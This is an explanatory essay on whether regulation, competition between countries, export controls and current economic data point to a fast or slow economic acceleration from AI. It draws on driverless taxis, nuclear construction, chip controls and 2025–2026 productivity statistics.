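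Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won a rule that studios may not treat AI-generated text as source material. Dorrell cites Senator Josh Hawley's call to ban self-driving cars and lorries to protect workers, and Cowen's prediction that opposition will grow once AI visibly changes people's lives.

Data centres have opponents for other reasons, including noise, water use and electricity prices. By early 2025, local opponents had blocked or delayed about 64 billion dollars' worth of US projects, including 18 billion dollars' worth that they had blocked, according to the research project Data Center Watch. A developer that loses in one county can often try another. By contrast, shipping companies can't easily do without a major port, so dockworkers have more power than most groups that AI might replace.

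School bans are easier to reverse. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the ban four months later, though some districts have since introduced new bans. These bans have little direct effect on economic output, but they show that public institutions will refuse a cheap and popular tool when they distrust its effects.

Tax changes could also slow automation, but probably not by much. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that US taxes add around 25 percent to the cost of labour and 5 percent to the cost of equipment and software, so a firm will replace a worker with a machine that costs up to 19 percent more before tax. If the tax rates were equal, a machine costing 19 percent more than the worker would have to become about 16 percent cheaper before the firm switched. That would delay the switch by about nine months if machine costs were falling by 20 percent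 a year.

### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving, but they argue that most obstacles lie outside the AI, so a smarter system can't remove them by improving itself. Earlier technology has already automated much of the easy work, and regulation or other outside limits often hold back automation of the rest. They give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century even though the drawbacks are obvious. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes that AI will transform the economy "over decades".

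Cowen adds that much of health care, education and government has little reason to adopt AI quickly, and that the Baumol effect makes these sectors a growing part of the economy. He also argues that once AI is very good, the least capable member of most teams will be a person, so a still better model will make little difference to what the team achieves.

Cowen guesses, partly because US growth has long been steady, that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent, the economy after thirty years would be 16 percent larger than it would have been without AI. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that present institutions could not survive explosive growth, so anyone who forecasts it is also forecasting a change of regime and large violations of property rights.

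These arguments are persuasive for hospitals and universities, whose customers can't easily switch to a competitor that uses AI better, but less so for makers of steel, machine tools and robots, which compete on cost and sell mostly to other firms. Air traffic control is close to the worst case for fast deployment, because one public body runs it and a mistake can kill hundreds of people. The steadiness of past growth is also weaker evidence than it seems, because no investment could increase the workforce then.

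### The case for a short delay

Binder expects AI workers to spread through the economy more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains. A new employee can learn how a factory works by reading the manuals and asking colleagues, and can fit into the firm's existing system, unlike an electric motor. Firms would need to reorganise much less for an AI with that ability than they did for electricity. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, borrows the same comparison from the researcher Steven Byrnes and concludes that firms make limited use of today's AI mainly because it still lacks important abilities.

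If missing abilities cause the delay, as Patel argues, use should rise sharply once AI can learn on the job, whereas if institutions cause it, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, little will change. Both causes operate today. AI is already able to help someone fill in New York's debt form, but the law is an obstacle. Other work, such as running a building site, is still beyond AI's abilities.

The comparison with skilled workers also has limits. Even a skilled surgeon who moves to a new country may need years to get a licence there. AI can't hold a licence or go to prison for negligence, so a person or company must be responsible for its work.

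Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023) uses a similar comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. The development of South Korea, China and India gave the world many more researchers and innovators, yet the US grew faster on average in the 1960s than it has recently. But most of these people worked in their own countries, which did grow quickly. So while the example is good evidence that foreign talent does little for American growth, it is poor evidence that a large new workforce does little for the economy it works in.

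If diffusion takes decades, as Narayanan expects, it matters as much as the date when AI able to do all this work is invented. Binder calls diffusion a "rounding error" because nobody knows whether that AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, which is fair if diffusion takes a few years.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. Governments could restrict the largest training runs, forbid AI in places such as courts and hospitals, or use copyright to keep data from developers. But the potential gain in wealth and military power would give every government a strong reason to relax such rules, and limits on training would become harder to enforce as AI got cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that, in computer vision, better software halves the computing needed for a given ability every 9 to 16 months. Together with their estimate of how fast computing gets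 cheaper, this implies that a $1 billion training run would cost between $2.5 million and $19 million five years later. Governments would need far more surveillance to keep track of everyone who could afford one.

They therefore expect AI rules to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear energy regulation. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but has not stopped it. They also cite England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its new industrial machines from other countries. It banned machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers, but people still smuggled out machines and plans.

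This example supports only part of their case, because England was trying to keep a technology from foreigners while using it freely at home. The example shows that secrets are hard to keep. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that this is true of AI too, since rivals can match the leading models within months. A government that wants a licensed doctor to sign each prescription faces a much easier task, because hospitals are easy to find and inspect, even if training AI becomes cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument therefore applies much more strongly to limits on who can build AI than to limits on where people may use it.

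In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours interview, the researcher argues that at least one government would probably allow deployment, mainly because the reward would be so large, and that others would then feel pressure to follow. Shulman considers today's building restrictions a poor guide because no city has ever had the chance to multiply its residents' incomes a hundredfold by allowing more construction.

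Yet housing also shows how long people can refuse a large gain. Shulman notes that homes in New York and San Francisco sell for several times what they cost to build, mainly because local rules prevent construction. The gain from building more has been obvious for decades, but it would go largely to developers and newcomers, while existing residents have the votes. So who receives the gain may matter more than how large it is. The dockworkers' pay rise suggests that groups with bargaining power will ask for a share, and if automation made an economy many times richer, paying them would be easy.

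### Could AI shorten the delays?

Shulman expects cheap AI lawyers to make complicated paperwork easier, and AI advisers to help officials and politicians adapt. Suppose the four years of permits consist of one year each for preparing documents, technical study by the authority, public consultation and lawsuits. AI could reduce the first two stages to weeks. Permits would then take about two years, and AI would have saved more time on them than robots could save on construction.

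The other two years are harder to remove. A council votes at its meetings, a consultation stays open for as long as the law requires, and a judge has to read the arguments. If opponents can use AI to write detailed objections with little effort, an authority that used to receive 50 might receive 5,000. Curl and colleagues expect overloaded judges either to take longer or to leave more of the work to assistants, which could lower the quality of decisions. They discuss ways round this, including wider use of private arbitration and trial schemes in which regulators relax the rules for approved services.

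Governments could also let AI decide simple cases and have people handle appeals. This would reduce delay more than any improvement in drafting, because an authority could decide more cases each year. But the law would have to change, and many people would reasonably want proof that the AI was fair before they accepted its decision to refuse them a permit or benefit.

### Delay as a choice

Delaying deployment is sometimes worth the cost. A new kind of robot might save a country 10 million dollars a year but have a one in ten chance of a fault that would cause 500 million dollars of damage. If a year of testing would find the fault, the delay would cost 10 million dollars in lost savings and avoid an expected loss of 50 million. Growth statistics would reflect the lost output but not the avoided accident, and if the accident did happen, the repairs would count as production.

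Erdil and Besiroglu accept that, for this reason, rules that slow growth may be wise. Fairness can also justify delay, for instance if it gives dockworkers time to retire or find other work. The economist Daniel Susskind, whom Dorrell quotes, thinks people may feel a moral duty to keep a person involved in medicine and politics even when a machine would do the job well.

Other delays protect hardly anyone. Most people sued over a debt in New York have no lawyer, so a rule that keeps a volunteer or a chatbot from explaining the form often leaves them with no help at all.

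## Would differences between countries' rules change the pace?

Differences between countries' rules would make rapid growth harder to prevent, because one large country that allowed it could speed up world growth by itself. A small country would have more trouble doing this, since it would need chips, energy and machinery from countries that could refuse to sell them. Wages, skills and existing industries, as well as rules, affect how soon a country adopts new technology.

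### The argument from competition

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that an automated economy could start in a "regulatory haven", a place that attracts investment by allowing what others forbid. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has already built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi partly by offering investors favourable conditions. If the United States kept out automated industry, he expects the UAE would let it in. Voters elsewhere would see the result and want the same, and their governments would worry about falling behind militarily.

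Binder makes the same argument about US states. If one state bans the robots, investors build in a neighbouring state, which collects the profits. If the whole United States gives up the technology and China doesn't, China soon has a far larger industrial base. An automated economy also needs no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers, so a small country with one could field more firepower than a much more populous country without one. If the United States and China both gave up the technology, they would still have to stop everyone else from using it.

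### What a head start is worth

Suppose two countries have equally large economies, and each would double its output every year once it allowed AI labour. One allows it two years before the other.

| Year | Early country | Late country | Early country's output as a multiple of the late country's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

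The early country becomes four times as large as the late one, and the ratio then stays the same. A lasting difference in growth rates is worse for the slower country because the ratio keeps rising. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 per year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. If both continued this way, it would produce five times as much after four years and eleven times as much after six. So a country can recover from a late start more easily than from rules that permanently halve its growth.

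The gap could also widen if larger economies grow faster, for example because they can afford more research. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to its size, and one country starts twice as large as another. If the larger country initially grows at 20% per year and the smaller at 10%, the larger would be six times as large after four years.

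But countries trade and copy one another. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form a larger economy and could grow faster. Late starters can also adopt technology without inventing it. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. For example, an American AI might teach workers in Germany to build robots in factories there, and Germany would then have the robots. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow everyone else only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

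A LessWrong commenter on the same essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks that copying would become much harder once AI did all the research, because there would be no human experts to bribe or hire away. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it.

In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (80000_Hours, 2026), Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that openly available AI models are currently around four months behind the best ones, though he expects the gap to grow. In an economy that doubles every year, a four-month lead means only 26 percent more output, while a rule that delayed deployment by four years would leave a country's economy one-sixteenth the size it would have been without the delay. Once AI can do most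 work, being allowed to use it could therefore matter more than having the best model.

### One fast region in a slow world

World growth is the average of countries' growth rates, weighted by their output, so a small region has a limited effect on it at first. If a region with 5 percent of world output grew 80 percent a year, Binder's estimate for full reinvestment with construction lags, and everyone else grew 3 percent, the world economy would grow about 7 percent in the first year.

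| Year | World growth during the year | Region's share of world output at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 percent | 8 percent |
| 2 | 9 percent | 14 percent |
| 3 | 14 percent | 22 percent |
| 4 | 20 percent | 33 percent |
| 5 | 28 percent | 46 percent |
| 6 | 39 percent | 60 percent |

World growth would pass the 30 percent threshold in the sixth year, even if no other country changed its rules. But that year depends heavily on the region's growth rate and starting size, as the next table shows. The slower rate in the table, 38 percent, is Binder's estimate when people consume part of the output.

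| Region's share of world output at the start | Region grows 80 percent a year | Region grows 38 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent, about the size of the UAE | Year 10 | Year 24 |
| 5 percent | Year 6 | Year 16 |
| 25 percent, about the size of the United States | Year 2 | Year 9 |

All these dates are too early, because a region would first need several years to shift towards capital goods. They also refer to physical output, not GDP.

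A fast-growing region would need enormous amounts of energy and materials. After five years of 80 percent annual growth, a region that began with 5 percent of world output would produce nearly as much as the whole world did at the start. If it used energy at today's average rate per unit of output, it would need about 17 terawatts. Solar farms covering every square kilometre of the UAE would supply roughly 2 terawatts. Even if each unit of electricity replaced three units of fuel, they would meet only about a third of the region's needs. The region would also need similarly large amounts of iron, copper and other materials. A small region would have to import most of them or expand beyond its borders, and Shulman suggests that it might build at sea or in trading partners' territory.

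The region would also need security, because a government that expected to become militarily helpless within five years might blockade it, sabotage its power plants or attack it. The military advantage therefore gives some countries a reason to join the race and others a reason to stop it early.

### Who could refuse to supply it

Advanced chips are the easiest input to withhold, because a few companies in a few countries make them. Chip makers depend on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading chips, and South Korean firms make much of the fast memory that AI chips need. American companies design most of the chips and own the strongest models.

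The US government has used this position to restrict sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It has changed the limits several times, and in December 2025 it agreed to let the chip designer Nvidia sell China a fairly powerful model, the H200. According to Binder, the government also put temporary export controls on an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release.

The UAE needs American permission too. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips. Using the earlier central estimate of the human brain's computing power, even 35,000 older chips could replace about 570,000 workers, if the software existed. That would matter a great deal to a small country, but the United States could refuse the next order, so the UAE can be a haven only as long as Washington allows it.

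Other countries also have some leverage. Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build its own leading AI model for about 500 billion dollars over four years, using around 3 million advanced chips. He expects the United States would try to stop them with tariffs, limits on chip exports or reduced intelligence sharing, and thinks they could respond by threatening to divert Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips. He doubts the project will happen, because no finance ministry wants to borrow so much for something with no clear buyer. He prefers a cheaper option, in which countries host data centres for American companies in exchange for guaranteed access to their models.

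Rich countries can also refuse to buy what a haven makes. The US Commerce Department adopted a rule in January 2025 that bans Chinese software in internet-connected cars starting with model year 2027, which in effect keeps Chinese driverless taxis off American roads. Such a ban would hurt a haven most in its early years, when it would have to sell abroad to pay for imported machines. Once it could make nearly everything itself, it could grow by selling factories and robots to its own firms, though a small country with little ore might never reach that point.

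Export controls have more effect on which countries grow than on whether the world economy grows. If the United States kept chips from everyone else but used them freely at home, its own economy, about a quarter of the world's, could still expand. To slow world growth substantially, the countries that control the supply of chips would have to limit their own use too.

### Which restrictions have held?

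Shulman thinks that people who expect AI to follow the path of nuclear power or genetically modified crops overlook how little those technologies offered any one country. France gets cheap electricity from its reactors, but it can't power the whole world, and no country lost a war because it had too few nuclear power plants. Nuclear weapons had no close substitute, so every great power built them. Other cases mostly fit this explanation:

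| Technology | What happened | What a country could gain by allowing or building it |
|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Many countries banned it, and nobody has confirmed a birth | Very little |
| Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Every country joined the treaty, and production almost ended | Little, because industry had substitutes and the treaty restricted trade with non-members |
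| Nuclear power | Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France and China kept theirs | Somewhat cheaper and cleaner electricity |
| Genetically modified crops | EU farmers grow very few, but the EU imports tens of millions of tonnes of soy a year, mostly modified | Moderately cheaper food and feed |
| Biological weapons | The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban and secretly ran a huge programme | A military advantage that was easy to hide |
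| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them | A very large military advantage |

AI labour is closer to nuclear weapons than to nuclear power, as Erdil and Besiroglu also argue, because countries have a strong incentive to adopt it. But a strong incentive doesn't guarantee that a technology spreads widely. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because making the material for a bomb takes large, specialised plants that inspectors can find, and partly because allies promised to protect countries that didn't build their own.

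Advanced chips have a similar weakness, since very few factories can make them. But the countries that already had nuclear weapons mostly kept them. The comparison therefore suggests that AI controls could keep many countries from building an automated economy but would do much less to stop the United States or China.

### Could the United States and China agree on limits?

Shulman accepts that an agreement between the great powers could slow growth considerably, because it would remove the fear of being overtaken. He hopes countries would hold back, perhaps doubling the economy every year instead of every month. He is more doubtful about a long halt, because voters would object if they knew that continued growth could soon cure fatal diseases. An agreement that limited growth to one doubling a year could still allow the economy to grow as fast as Binder's maximum.

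The US and China have begun talks but are far from such an agreement. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Nothing announced so far would limit how many robots or automated factories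 either country could build.

Leicht says in the 80,000 Hours interview that even equal limits would be hard to negotiate. The United States has staked much more of its economic strategy on leading in AI, while China is catching up in chip-making and doing well at using AI. A pause in developing the best models would therefore hurt the United States more, and China would have to give up something else in return. Leicht thinks a narrower ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement is more realistic, because governments can't monitor that process.

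Governments would also have to check that the other side kept its promise. Chips are probably easier to count than robots, but Shulman warns that a system for tracking them would take years to set up. If AI were improving quickly by the time governments wanted an agreement, it could be too late to start building that system.

### Rules and results in late 2026

| | United States | European Union | China | UAE |
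|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI rules | Separate federal and state rules | One broad law, partly postponed | Checks on public AI services, with a wider law planned | Mostly guidelines and rules for particular industries |
| Driverless taxis | Large and growing service | Trials | Commercial service in several cities | Commercial service in Abu Dhabi |
| Time to build a recent nuclear reactor | 10 years | 17 years (France) | 5.5 years | 8 years |

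The EU has the strictest general AI law, but it has delayed part of it. The AI Act places extra duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on companies that make or use AI for "high-risk" purposes like hiring and credit decisions. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment also postponed the duties for AI built into products that already need safety approval, from August 2027 to August 2028. This is some evidence for the argument from competition, because supporters of the delay said that European firms were falling behind. But the amendment kept the duties, and it added a ban on apps that create fake nude images.

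China controls AI tightly but also pushes hard for its use. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of AI service to the public, and a government plan from August 2025 aims for 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reports in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. A country can therefore have strict rules about what a chatbot may say and still automate its factories quickly. Industrial growth depends less on the number of AI laws than on whether firms can build plants and install machines.

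### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis show how differently the same technology can spread. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It also aimed to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling the fleet in ten weeks. It served 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*) and was preparing to enter countries including Japan, Germany and France.

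Even where the law allows Waymo's driverless service, it isn't yet efficient. In California alone, Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in September 2026, or 51,000 a day. But its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Europe is years behind the United States and China in self-driving taxis. Tuoi Tre News' *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026) describes the business as booming in those two countries and only emerging in Europe, where companies were starting trials in several capitals. Digital Journal's version of the same news agency story reports that the trials were seven years behind schedule. In June 2026, France, Germany, Italy and 14 other countries agreed to coordinate testing across borders, according to Euronews' *Robotaxis are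 coming to Europe* (2026).

Part of the difference comes from how governments approve cars. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and states decide whether the cars may operate without a driver. In the EU, an authority must approve each type of car before anyone can sell it. EU rules from 2022 limited approval of fully driverless cars to 1,500 of each type a year. At that rate, adding the 16,000 cars that Waymo wants by the end of 2027 would take more than ten years, unless the company used several types or got separate national approvals.

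US safety standards were also restrictive. They were written for cars with steering wheels, so a manufacturer needed an exemption to leave the wheel out, and the exemption covered at most 2,500 cars a year. Waymo avoided the problem by keeping the wheel. *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026) reported that by July 2026 US regulators were considering dropping the steering wheel requirement, while China was preparing a mandatory national safety standard for highly automated cars. Suppliers expected both changes to speed up deployment. A clear standard can help a company as much as a looser one, because the company then knows what to build.

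Rules don't explain the whole gap. Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, but five years later companies there were still testing. INDUSTRIEMAGAZIN's *Fahrerlose Robotaxis* also attributes the gap to Europe's narrow streets and open questions about who pays after an accident. No European company has spent as much on the technology for as long as Waymo has.

The UAE has no such company either, but it let in foreign ones. WeRide, a Chinese firm, began a commercial service without safety drivers in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. This suggests that Europe could have had driverless taxis sooner if it had been as willing to approve them, though Abu Dhabi's wide, modern roads also made driverless driving easier.

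Wages also affect the pace. If a taxi runs 4,000 hours a year, replacing the driver saves 80,000 dollars in a country where drivers earn 20 dollars an hour, but only 16,000 in one where they earn 4 dollars. If the driverless system costs 30,000 dollars a year, including remote staff, it will spread in the first country and not in the second, even with identical laws.

### Power plants

Power plants affect how fast an economy can build factories much more than taxis do, and their construction times differ widely between countries. France's Flamanville 3 reactor took 17 years from first concrete to first electricity, while Vogtle 3 in the US state of Georgia took 10, Barakah 1 in the UAE took 8, and Fuqing 5 in China took 5.5.

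Different rules alone don't explain why Chinese builders work three times as fast as French ones. China builds its usual designs quickly partly because the same crews and suppliers build them repeatedly. When China built the new American reactor design used at Vogtle, its first one, Sanmen 1, took about nine years, only a year less than Vogtle. Much of the delay at Vogtle came from an unfinished design, inexperienced suppliers and the bankruptcy of the main contractor, Westinghouse.

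The UAE had never built a nuclear reactor, so it hired a South Korean company that had. A small state can therefore import expertise as well as equipment, as long as someone is willing to sell them.

China's lead is even clearer in total capacity. Its National Energy Administration reported that generating capacity grew 16 percent in 2025, mostly from solar and wind. American developers added about 53 gigawatts, or roughly 4 percent of US capacity, before subtracting closures. China's figure is close to the 17 percent a year in Binder's central case for the first doubling of electricity output. But solar panels produce nothing at night, and China's electricity use grew only about 5 percent. If China made AI labour work first, or could buy it, the power industry would probably slow growth less there than in America.

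China's lead also has several causes. It makes most of the world's solar panels, its state-owned banks and grid companies pay for much of the construction, and its demand for electricity has been rising for decades. Faster American permits would help, but they wouldn't create those conditions.

### How much do rules explain?

Economists at the IMF and the OECD have estimated how much countries might gain from AI in the near future. Their estimates are far below Binder's because they cover AI that helps with some tasks, not full automation, but they are still useful for comparing countries.

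In *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies* (2025), Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker over a decade in countries such as the United States and Britain. The estimated gains in some other large rich economies are up to 50% smaller. The two main reasons are that American and British workers are more likely to work in finance, software and similar services, where AI can do more, and that firms there adopt AI faster. Of these two differences, only the speed of adoption depends much on AI rules.

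*AI and Productivity in Europe* (2025), an IMF working paper by Misch and colleagues, estimates that AI will raise European productivity by about 1 percent in total over five years. Richer countries gain more, partly because higher wages give firms more reason to automate. The paper also estimates that licensing requirements, AI safety rules and data privacy laws could together reduce the gains by more than 30 percent, to less than 0.7 percent, if they halve AI's usefulness in the work they cover. Nobody has measured whether the rules have that large an effect on AI's usefulness.

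Differences between rich and poor countries are larger. In another IMF paper from 2025, *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap*, Cerutti and colleagues find that advanced economies could gain more than twice as much as low-income ones. They attribute this to differences in industry mix, preparedness, and access to data and technology. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Countries score higher on the IMF's measure of preparedness if they have good legal frameworks, skills and digital infrastructure, so having fewer rules doesn't necessarily raise a country's score.

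Labour law may be the most important kind of rule. Leicht expects competition between firms that combine people with AI and firms that employ almost no one. If workers can't move quickly to the tasks where they still add value, the mixed firms will lose, and their workers will lose their jobs anyway. Strict job protection could therefore delay automation within existing firms but make it more sudden when new competitors arrive.

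Evidence from the spread of computers supports part of this. Christopher Gust and Jaime Marquez compared 13 industrial countries and found that, in the 1990s, those with more burdensome regulation, especially of the labour market, invested less in information technology and had slower productivity growth. But the sample was small, and the countries differed in many other ways.

In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found a better way to separate rules from other causes by comparing firms operating in Europe under the same laws. American-owned firms got more productivity out of computers than other multinationals did, and European establishments got more out of their computers after American companies took them over. The main reason was how the Americans managed people, including their readiness to promote good workers and remove poor ones.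 European law did not prevent these gains, but it may have discouraged European firms from learning to manage that way.

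## Do today's data and forecasts point to an acceleration?

Official statistics for autumn 2026 show a boom in building AI infrastructure but no clear acceleration of the whole economy. US productivity is growing at about its average rate since 1947, and most forecasters expect GDP growth to stay near its current rate for decades. These figures and forecasts are weak evidence about what would happen after full automation, because growth could stay slow until machines can do nearly everything.

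### Output and productivity

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so output rose by about 1.1 percent in those three months. The rate varies a lot from quarter to quarter. It was 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

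U.S. GDP growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). The IMF expects the U.S. economy to grow 2.3 percent in 2026 and world growth to fall from 3.5 percent in 2025 to 3.1 percent, the Associated Press reports. But the forecast is based on oil prices about 41 percent higher than in 2025, and IMF economists think the AI boom is offsetting part of the damage. Slower world growth therefore doesn't show that AI has had no effect.

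Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a more direct test, because AI that helps or replaces workers should raise it. The table gives its yearly growth from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (December 2026).

| Period | All US business except farming | US manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 2.2 percent (since 1947) | 2.0 percent (since 1987) |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 percent | 0.1 percent |
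| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 percent | −0.1 percent |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade, but only to its long-run average. AI can explain little of the improvement since 2019, because hardly any firms used it before 2023. In the latest quarter, nonfarm productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent with no increase in hours worked, but one quarter is too short a period to judge. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary estimate for that quarter was 3.6 percent, and it put growth for the year at 2.1 percent in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

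The manufacturing column matters most for Binder's calculation. It shows that American factory output has grown by only 0.1 percent a year since late 2019.

Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation would lower this share, and full automation would push it towards zero. But the share was already falling in the 2000s, long before today's AI, so the record low alone doesn't show that AI is replacing workers.

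### Building data centres and using AI

AI adds to GDP when companies build data centres and, separately, when people use AI to produce more. Building contributes to growth only while spending keeps rising. Suppose a company spends 10 billion dollars on a data centre, including 6 billion on imported chips. Investment rises by 10 billion, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by 4 billion. If the company builds an identical data centre the next year, GDP is no higher than the year before.

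Business investment is rising fast. It grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 percent, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey 2026). These are first estimates, and BEA has since revised total investment upwards. The economist James Hamilton points out in his Econbrowser post that the net contribution to GDP was more modest because firms imported much of the equipment.

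Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to US growth in 2025 and would add a similar amount in 2026. That contribution is about a sixth of the growth the IMF expects, and less than half the size of BEA's latest revision to a single quarter's growth. Some of the spending may also displace other construction. Rainey says data centres crowded out home construction, which fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent, but Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, attributes the fall to high mortgage rates.

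The use of AI is harder to find in the accounts. When a bakery pays for an AI subscription, statisticians count it as an input, like flour, so GDP rises only if the bakery makes more or better bread. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of 100 billion dollars by July 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). That equals about 0.3 percent of US GDP, and some of it came from other countries. Even if customers gained three dollars of output for every dollar they paid, the total gain would be only about 1 percent of GDP, spread over several years.

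Companies are borrowing heavily to build before this revenue arrives. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than 300 billion dollars of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). Anthropic alone has about 895 billion dollars of future spending commitments, Fortune reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter level of 17 billion dollars. If revenue grows too slowly to cover such commitments, investment will fall, which will slow economic growth even if AI keeps improving.

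### How many firms use AI, and how much

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter to over two thirds, mainly because they count different things. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 3.7 percent used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10 percent did by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to around 18 percent. Joining the two series would show a surge in use that came only from the new wording.

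Under the new question, AI use rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, it averaged 40.7 percent over recent surveys, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the business customers of Ramp, a company that handles business payments, were paying for AI by September 2026, but these customers are not a random sample of firms.

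Even firms that use AI may not use it much. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69 percent used AI, but the executives used it an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Tabarrok describes similar answers from the Census survey: 95.7 percent of firms reported no change in employment because of AI, 2.3 percent an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease.

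Todd estimates that 5.7 percent of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025. If AI cut the time those tasks took by a quarter, it would have saved about 1.4 percent of all working time. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that is less than half a percentage point a year. A gain that small would be hard to detect in productivity data, because BLS can revise the figure for a single quarter by more than a point.

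### AI can do far more freelance work than a year ago

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, such as animation, product design and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its newest public model.

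US unemployment was 4.0 percent that month, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). The contrast is partly because the GDP and productivity figures end in September, before this model came out, and because firms take time to reorganise around a new tool.

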